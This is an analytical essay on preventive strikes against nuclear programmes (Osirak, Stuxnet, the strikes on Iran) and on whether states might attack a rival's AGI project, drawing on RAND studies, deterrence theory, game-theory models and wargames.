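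A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, and centrifuges can raise that share to about 90% for weapons. Reactors and centrifuges also have peaceful uses, so a rival can seldom be sure what a programme is for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build bombs.

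### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different type that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France would not supply it. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had already fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. After Israel attacked the reactor, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would have built several bombs and that "another Holocaust would have happened".

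Israel tried diplomacy and sabotage before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), Ford, a US Air Force officer who interviewed Israeli policymakers, described diplomatic pressure to delay the project. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) reports that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores in an explosion at a French factory in 1979, and may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Iran also bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, but did little damage.

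On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, before it had operated. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay. Part of the disagreement is about how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Israel estimated 8 kilograms a year, France 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq could have made enough for one in under eight months by Israel's estimate, or in five years by the CIA's.

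Both calculations assume that nobody would have noticed. Reiter points out that French technicians were at the reactor all the time, and that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France supplied that fuel and could have cut it off.

After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm Osirak was in ruins, while Jafar's team secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere.

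Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. An article from USC Dornsife quotes her describing Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized". She also found that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years later.

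Defenders of the raid emphasise that this route was harder. Jeremy Tamsett, who Reiter thinks makes the best case for the raid, says Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because enrichment caused problems it would have avoided with plutonium. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, adds that a modest delay was enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme permanently.

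Reiter replies that Tamsett's figure for the reactor's plutonium output, 25 kilograms a year, is three times even Israel's estimate. He also thinks Iraq would not have had a weapon by 1991 even without the raid, because it had not solved its problems with bomb design.

Reiter has the better argument about the reactor. It is harder to know whether Iraq would have started a large secret programme without the raid, since it was fighting Iran and had wanted a bomb for years. One Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, says Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in 1979, though former colleagues accuse Hamza of exaggerating. It seems clear that the raid did not end the danger. The war that followed Saddam's invasion of Kuwait ended it, and nobody planning an air strike in 1981 could have counted on that war.

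### Stuxnet

Iran's programme was a harder target than Osirak because much of it was underground. By 2006 Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz, and Israeli leaders feared a bomb in the hands of a government that openly wanted Israel gone. The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council that year. The council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). American officials also worried that Israel would bomb Natanz and pull them into a war.

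Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, was a way to damage Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. It made centrifuges at Natanz fail while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed. Obama administration officials told David Sanger of the *New York Times* that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, because Iran soon replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

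Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, which supports Barzashka's view. It had also invested in its own hackers, and US officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Perhaps the best argument for Stuxnet is that it may have helped persuade Israel to hold off bombing long enough for diplomats to reach a deal. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

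### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran later broke its limits. According to the IAEA, by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

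American and Iranian negotiators met several times in the spring of 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States later joined the campaign with its largest bunker-busting bombs. The campaign lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day. They still do not know exactly where it is.

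President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported that Trump cited preventing an Iranian bomb as a major reason for the war, even though he maintained that the first strikes had ended the programme. Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026) reported that in early December Iran was telling the United States to choose between negotiations and another war.

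There is good evidence that the bombing stopped work at the known sites. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. But much of the uranium probably survived. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited an assessment that 265 to 287 kilograms of it may be buried at Isfahan. Iran stores most of it in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a small team could move if the tunnels were open. Experts quoted in the Hebrew edition of ynet thought Iran could still make a bomb in less than a year.

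The delay is so uncertain because outsiders can no longer check Iran's nuclear programme fully. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, though Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reported that the country remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors have since visited the power station at Bushehr but none of the bombed sites. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any penalty.

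Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while Trump is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It may be using the threats as an excuse, but it also has reason to worry, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help an enemy choose targets. Yet the United States has more reason to make threats when nobody can tell it where the uranium is.

Much of the suspicion now falls on Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Yeung (2026) reported in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* that Israel believes Iran has moved uranium and advanced centrifuges there. Vujanovic (2026) reported in *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* that the complex may be too deep for American bombs. The Pentagon has been testing weapons that might reach deeper, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

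Braut-Hegghammer warned about this kind of target in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. She suggested that a strike might persuade a country with little nuclear equipment to give up, because starting again would cost too much. But it might speed up the programme of a country that could already make bomb material and had not decided to build a bomb, which is how she described Iran. In June 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported second-hand that some Western officials thought the risk of a secret Iranian bomb was higher than before the first strikes. There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build one, though a secret decision might not leave any.

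### When states attack, in numbers

Three cases are too few to show what usually leads to an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested which circumstances made a country more likely to do either when the target did not yet have nuclear weapons.

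A violent history between the two countries mattered a great deal in Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.006. If past violence made no difference, a link that strong would turn up by chance only about once in 200 tries. Another team reran the calculation in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result, which rules out arithmetic errors but not errors in the data.

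Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back from attacking nuclear programmes. Governments that felt threatened enough accepted serious consequences.

The finding about past violence is easy to believe, but the one about retaliation needs more caution because there were few attacks to study, and Iraq was the target in several of them. Fuhrmann's own case histories also include governments that held back because of the likely consequences, and an average can easily hide a few such decisions. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved an attack before calling it off at the last minute, partly because officials expected the world to condemn it.

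### The attack on China that never happened

China's nuclear programme frightened American leaders in the early 1960s. China had fought American troops in Korea a decade earlier, and Mao Zedong talked calmly about nuclear war. Fuhrmann writes that President Kennedy seriously considered using force. His officials discussed sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons against the Chinese sites.

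The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, drawing on declassified documents, report that Kennedy first sought Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev was not interested, even though China and the Soviet Union had fallen out by then.

In 1964 a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued that fear of a Chinese bomb was exaggerated. China would have a few bombs against America's thousands, so it would hardly dare to use them. An attack might miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild any that were destroyed. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

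Waiting turned out well for the United States, whose president visited Beijing less than eight years later. It did have a downside, since China later helped Pakistan build a bomb. But an attack in 1964 could have started a war with the world's most populous country over a danger that proved manageable, at least for America.

### Why most programmes were left alone

Most countries that explored nuclear weapons had no enemy frightened enough to bomb them. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was on poor terms with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war against each other. Only the Soviet Union might have attacked Britain's programme, and doing so would have risked war with the United States.

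Fuhrmann also found that every country attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built bombs or considered building them. He suggests that dictators seem more likely to use a bomb because nobody at home can restrain them. That may be part of the explanation, but most of those democracies also had powerful allies.

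Some governments feared a rival's nuclear programme but lacked the means to attack it successfully. Destroying a single site can set back a programme that depends on it, as Iraq's did in 1981 and Syria's did in 2007. Iran had at least half a dozen important sites, so Israel needed a much larger campaign and American help.

In other cases, states held back because they expected to lose too much. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's reactors, but it made a deal with North Korea instead because Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. Restraint has failed too, as when that deal collapsed within a decade and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

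Leaders can overestimate the political backlash from a raid. When Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007, he refused, expecting "severe blowback" from an attack without warning. Israel then bombed it alone, and few leaders complained. Syria bulldozed the ruins and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt the reactor, which makes this the clearest success of any peacetime raid on a nuclear programme.

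### What carries over to AI

A large data centre is at least as easy to find as a reactor, since it covers many acres and draws as much electricity as a city. Advanced AI chips are scarce, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of them. A country that lost its biggest data centres could not replace them quickly, so bombing them could slow AI development for a while.

But the trained models could survive, because developers can keep copies elsewhere. Iran's uranium was the most dangerous part of its programme and also the easiest to move, and a model is far easier to move. A surviving copy would need chips to run on, but far fewer than it took to train. Bombing also doesn't remove what engineers know, as Israel found when Jafar went back to work.

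An attacker would also find it harder to time a strike on an AI project. Inspectors could report how much uranium Iran had enriched and to what level, and governments knew that 90% was weapons grade. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI laboratory is to building a system that could overpower other countries. A frightened government might therefore attack a project that would never have succeeded, or wait until a project had already succeeded.

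Private ownership complicates attacks on AI projects. Companies, not governments, own most of the leading projects, and the data centres they use also serve banks and hospitals. Some of these data centres may be in countries that have no part in the dispute. Private ownership doesn't guarantee safety, though, since Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 war.

Withholding supplies may apply to AI better than bombing does. France could have kept Iraq from making a bomb at Osirak by withholding fuel, and a country that controls the supply of chips can withhold those. But Iraq learned to manage without French fuel, and a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to make its own.

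The biggest difference with AI is that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. In Fuhrmann's history, American officials considered attacking the Soviet programme in the 1950s and Soviet leaders considered attacking China's in 1969, when both targets already had the bomb, but neither went ahead. Only Iraq attacked a nuclear-armed state's programme, firing missiles at Israel's reactor in 1991 that landed nowhere near it. The finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers comes from cases where the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about an attack on the United States or China.

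If a state did try to stop a rival's AI, it would more likely choose covert sabotage like Stuxnet than an air raid, because it could deny the sabotage and the victim could choose not to respond. But Stuxnet broke only about a ninth of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. A government might take a much bigger risk if it thought its nuclear weapons would soon be useless against a rival's AI and did not trust the rival's promises.

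## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AGI? RAND's study and its critics

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should be able to agree on something close to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes can't. One reason he gave was the commitment problem: a bargain can fail because the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power make this problem dangerous. A government that feared AGI would cause such a shift might prefer to fight before it happened.

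### A worked example

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 each year for five years. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining year. Today each state has a 0.5 chance of winning. Next year one of them will have AGI, and the other's chance will fall to 0.05. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If the declining state attacks now, it expects half of five years' prizes minus the cost of the war, or 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4. If it waits and fights next year, it expects only 0.05 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.1. Its rival knows this, so once the rival has AGI, it never needs to offer more than 0.1 for those four years combined. Today the rival can offer at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state, which is less than 2.4, so it attacks.

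Both states lose by this. The rival would willingly promise 0.35 a year for the last four years on top of this year's prize. That would give the declining state 2.4 (1 + 4 × 0.35), as much as it expects from war, and leave the rival with 2.6, more than the 2.4 it expects from fighting. But once the rival has AGI, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no court could force it to. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* concludes that a declining state may choose a damaging war on good terms now rather than accept peace on bad terms later.

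The declining state won't attack if its losses from war would be large enough. Suppose it would lose 2, as it might in a nuclear war. Attacking now is then worth only 0.5 to it. Fighting later would be worse than getting nothing, so the rival can give it nothing after this year. But this year's prize alone is worth 1, which is more than attacking is worth, so the state keeps the peace.

Doubt about whether AGI will shift the balance of power also makes war less likely. Suppose war costs 0.1 again, but AGI has only a 20% chance of shifting the balance. If the balance stays where it is, the declining state can expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 over the last four years. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 2.54, compared with 2.4 for attacking. The state attacks only if it thinks the chance of a shift is above about 28%.

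The speed of a state's decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls in steps, from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and finally 0.05. The rival can then keep the peace by handing over 0.9 of the prize in the first year, then 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and nothing. These shares add up to 2.4, and the declining state would not do better by attacking in any year. It ends up as weak as it would after a sudden drop to 0.05, but it declines slowly enough for the rival to compensate it.

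The example favours the attacker by assuming that a war settles everything. A raid on a few data centres would leave most of the conflict unresolved. The record of strikes on nuclear sites shows that the attacker may gain only a delay, and then face the same choice again against an angrier rival.

### What RAND's study looks at

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this theory to AI. Burdette and Demelash wrote it for RAND, a non-profit research organisation that shaped much early American thinking about nuclear weapons. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

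The framework begins with the shift in power that leaders expect. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country's lead will last. Technologies usually take years to spread through an economy and an army, which gives other countries time to catch up. If a rival could steal or copy the leading model within months, there would be little reason to go to war over the lead.

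Leaders would also ask whether an attack would work. Their options would range from hacking to bombing to full-scale war, and each would do a different amount of damage to an AI project. A six-month delay might be valuable to a country that was seven months behind and could use the time to catch up, but it would be worth much less to one that was ten years behind.

A state considering an attack must also weigh retaliation and the risk that a small strike grows into a general war. Governments can prepare by making their AI projects harder to attack. Burdette and Demelash suggest "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that a project does not depend on a few vulnerable buildings. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this kind of resilience however the race turns out.

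The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as demands the rival will make once it is strong enough to enforce them. In the worked example, the rival took everything it could after getting AGI, which is the worst case. The declining state would have no reason to attack if it trusted the rival to leave it more than 0.35 a year. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few people in London expected an American invasion. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that past violence made attacks on nuclear programmes more likely, which also suggests that this variable matters a lot.

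Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. One reason is that a leader would have to believe four things at once: that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that the rival will use its advantage ruthlessly, that force can stop this, and that the war will stay limited. If the beliefs were independent and each had an even chance of being held, a leader would hold all four one time in 16. They are probably linked, though, since a leader who fears a rival will more readily believe alarming things about its technology.

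RAND's study also reaches a more surprising conclusion, that a state is likelier to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The country that gets AGI first may have more reason to use force than a rival trying to stop it, although most discussion imagines a desperate China striking an American laboratory. The first country would know what the technology could do, which removes much of the doubt that prevented an attack in the example. Its AGI might also make an attack easier. A commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, likewise suggests that the first country to get AGI might attack the others before they get it too.

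The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, which is some evidence against this fear. But the American arsenal was small, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in response. A country with a monopoly on AGI might think it had less to lose by using it.

### The trap in racing for superintelligence

Some Americans think the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument and examines its implications.

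People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. But if American leaders understand it, Chinese and Russian leaders can too. They would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and have a strong reason to stop it.

The United States could avoid this danger by building superintelligence in secret, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too big to hide. It might also be safe if China thought it could win the race itself, because China would then rather keep competing than attack. But China would believe that only if the race were close, in which case the United States might lose. So a larger lead makes the United States more likely to win the race but also gives its rivals more reason to attack.

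Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could have reason to attack a nuclear power to save itself, even though the response might destroy it, because it could hope for a limited war, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. In the worked example, the attacker would be betting that the cost was closer to 0.1 than to 2. It would also have to strike before the system was finished. If nuclear weapons could still deter a country with a finished superintelligence, the superintelligence would not have given that country a decisive advantage.

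This argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because they think the winner will dominate the world. It is less reliable as a forecast, because Katzke and Futerman adopt the racers' assumptions without defending them. The limited attack they describe would also be hard to carry out, because it would have to do enough damage to remove America's lead without provoking a massive response, and the attacker would have to guess both thresholds.

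### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could make nuclear weapons useless. A country has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. As long as both sides have this ability, striking first is suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, who has studied AI's effect on nuclear weapons, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that it is the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence.

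To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear rival, a country would need to destroy or disable nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, or shoot down nearly everything the rival launched. Fearon, the theorist of the commitment problem, thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible. He gives his reasons in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

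A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The attacker's AI would therefore have no real data for estimating the strike's chance of success. The defender could make the strike even harder by using decoys or having a commander choose routes by a private coin toss, which no intelligence could predict.

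Destroying every warhead in a country's arsenal requires extremely high reliability. Suppose the country has 300 separately hidden warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is about 5%. Even with 99.9% reliability, there is about a one in four chance that at least one warhead survives, and one is enough to destroy the centre of a city.

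Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that doubted its missiles would get through could deliver bombs another way. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and might do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in large inland lakes.

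He also argues that economic strength matters less against a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a war even if it cared less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers depends more on how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. By this reasoning, a country made enormously rich by AGI could not simply dictate terms to China or the United States.

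Fearon in effect denies that the declining state's prospects in the worked example would fall to 0.05. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that AGI in ordinary warfare would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories rare. Policymakers who agreed with either view would have little reason to start a war over AGI.

The best reply is that the 5% figure depends on an attacker having to destroy each warhead separately, while hacking the system that sends launch orders could disable many at once. LawAI imagines an AGI attacking an enemy's cyber defences with the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings. Fearon answers that countries can cut these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, and that damage to communications would be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the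 defender restored contact.

A deeper objection is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Fearon doubts that it is useful to define something we cannot conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who speculate about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

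They are right that ignorance should not reassure anyone, but Fearon has a good answer. If we assume AGI could have any power that physics allows, including control over people's minds, no defence is worth discussing and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere by force. Racing to build AGI would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with that power.

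Fearon's case is weaker for small arsenals than for large, well-prepared ones. It also depends on defenders having time to respond. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against existing forces, and that restoring deterrence could be costly and dangerous. A new class of submarine takes many years to build. If AI took only months to make existing submarines easy to find, even a temporary weakness could frighten a government into acting.

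### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also wrote an essay for the volume, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than its real capabilities. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike has the same motive to attack whether or not the rival really will.

Leaders' disbelief can therefore prevent a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They may also doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's project. And it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over programmers training a model, which looks harmless compared with soldiers massing on a border.

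The same authors give reasons not to rely on this. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the government could see that the rival's AI was already in an intelligence explosion. They add that AI's growing role in writing code for AI research is arguably an early stage of one. As that evidence accumulates, disbelief will offer less protection.

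AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of what it can do are often unreliable. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. In another of Fearon's explanations for war, the sides fail to agree because they have different information about who would win. Hidden cyberattacks make this problem worse, because a country may enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy has already broken into its systems.

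Clark concludes from the RAND study that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack. But few people would want to keep leaders ignorant, and ignorance wouldn't last anyway, because AI companies advertise what they are building. Understanding the technology early would at least give leaders time to negotiate, instead of perhaps a few weeks in a crisis to decide whether to trust an enemy or bomb it.

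Experts disagree about whether a faster race would reduce this danger. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks the riskiest time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states must guess at each other's progress, and that a quicker and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

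Kreps is probably right that confusion can start wars. But her remedy requires transparency as well as speed, and countries in a race usually become more secretive. The worked example also suggests that a slower shift in power is easier to manage. Uncertainty can even help. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of another RAND paper, argues that uncertainty about AGI can strengthen the pressure to attack but can also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

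### Games that rehearse the crisis

Researchers study how an AGI crisis might unfold by asking people to act one out. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one called Two Moonshots.

The players advised an imaginary American president, and someone acting as the national security adviser led the discussion. American intelligence first reported that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American AI company asked for government help because it had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI. The players had to judge how much of this to believe before choosing a response.

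The players' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would bring. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

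This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that beliefs about the size and permanence of the advantage drive the risk. The readiness to skip normal procedures is especially worrying because those procedures give officials time to discover that a company has exaggerated its claim. But six games are far too few to estimate how likely an attack is. All the players advised the American side, so we cannot infer from the results how Chinese officials would react. People in a game also do not bear the consequences of their advice.

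Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) described another exercise, a board game in which players represent the main actors in the AI race, including both the Chinese and American governments. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Players may be bolder than real leaders because losing a game has no real consequences, but the games show that ordinary people in these roles can persuade themselves to attack.

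### What the equilibrium models add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) replaces the players with a mathematical model of two states that always choose whatever is best for them. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly.

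For illustration, suppose the United States and China each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4, and the victim gets 0. Each state does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages. So both choose sabotage and get 1 each. Root's first model has this structure. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

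Root then made the model more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition made the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheaters in later rounds. That threat may matter less in a race for AGI, since a state that wins decisively need not fear punishment.

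Cooperation became possible when Root added dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as AI escaping control or terrorists using it. An advantage is worth less if gaining it also raises the chance that everyone dies. An earlier RAND model, also a prisoner's dilemma, similarly suggested that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

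Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. If racing could lead to war, loss of control or dictatorship at home, a state whose rival held back would be better off holding back too. They call this a trust dilemma. In the illustration, sabotaging a cooperative rival would be worth 2 instead of 4. Each state should then cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so, and otherwise sabotage. In that case, the two countries need a reliable way to check on each other.

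The models can't show which game the two countries are playing, because that depends on payoffs the modeller has to assume. A cautious leader who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone faces a trust dilemma, while one who thinks the danger is a myth faces a prisoner's dilemma. If the leaders disagree, each may misread the other. The RAND study acknowledges that its model leaves out much of the real race, presumably including the companies developing the AI.

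Donors who have long warned about AI, including the investor Jaan Tallinn, partly fund RAND's work on AGI, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely does not seem slanted towards these donors' views.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

China would have the most reason to attack if its leaders believed that American superintelligence was close and would end China's independence. There is little public evidence that they believe both. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of such a race. American policy has not fit a race either, since Washington has allowed some advanced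 Nvidia chips to go to China.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, also judges that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that thinks its rival's approach will fail has no reason to bomb it. But IAPS expects China to follow American progress closely, with skilled spies and probably with access to much of what happens inside American projects. If the sceptics were wrong, Chinese leaders might find out before the public did.

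Mueller also suggests that China's leaders may have no interest in an attack because they would rather be "fast followers", letting American companies pay for the breakthroughs and then copying them. That strategy works well if AI spreads easily, but fails if the first country to reach superintelligence can stop everyone else from getting it.

Chinese attitudes may be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. If officials there came to take the idea seriously, disbelief would no longer keep them from attacking to stop a rival's AGI.

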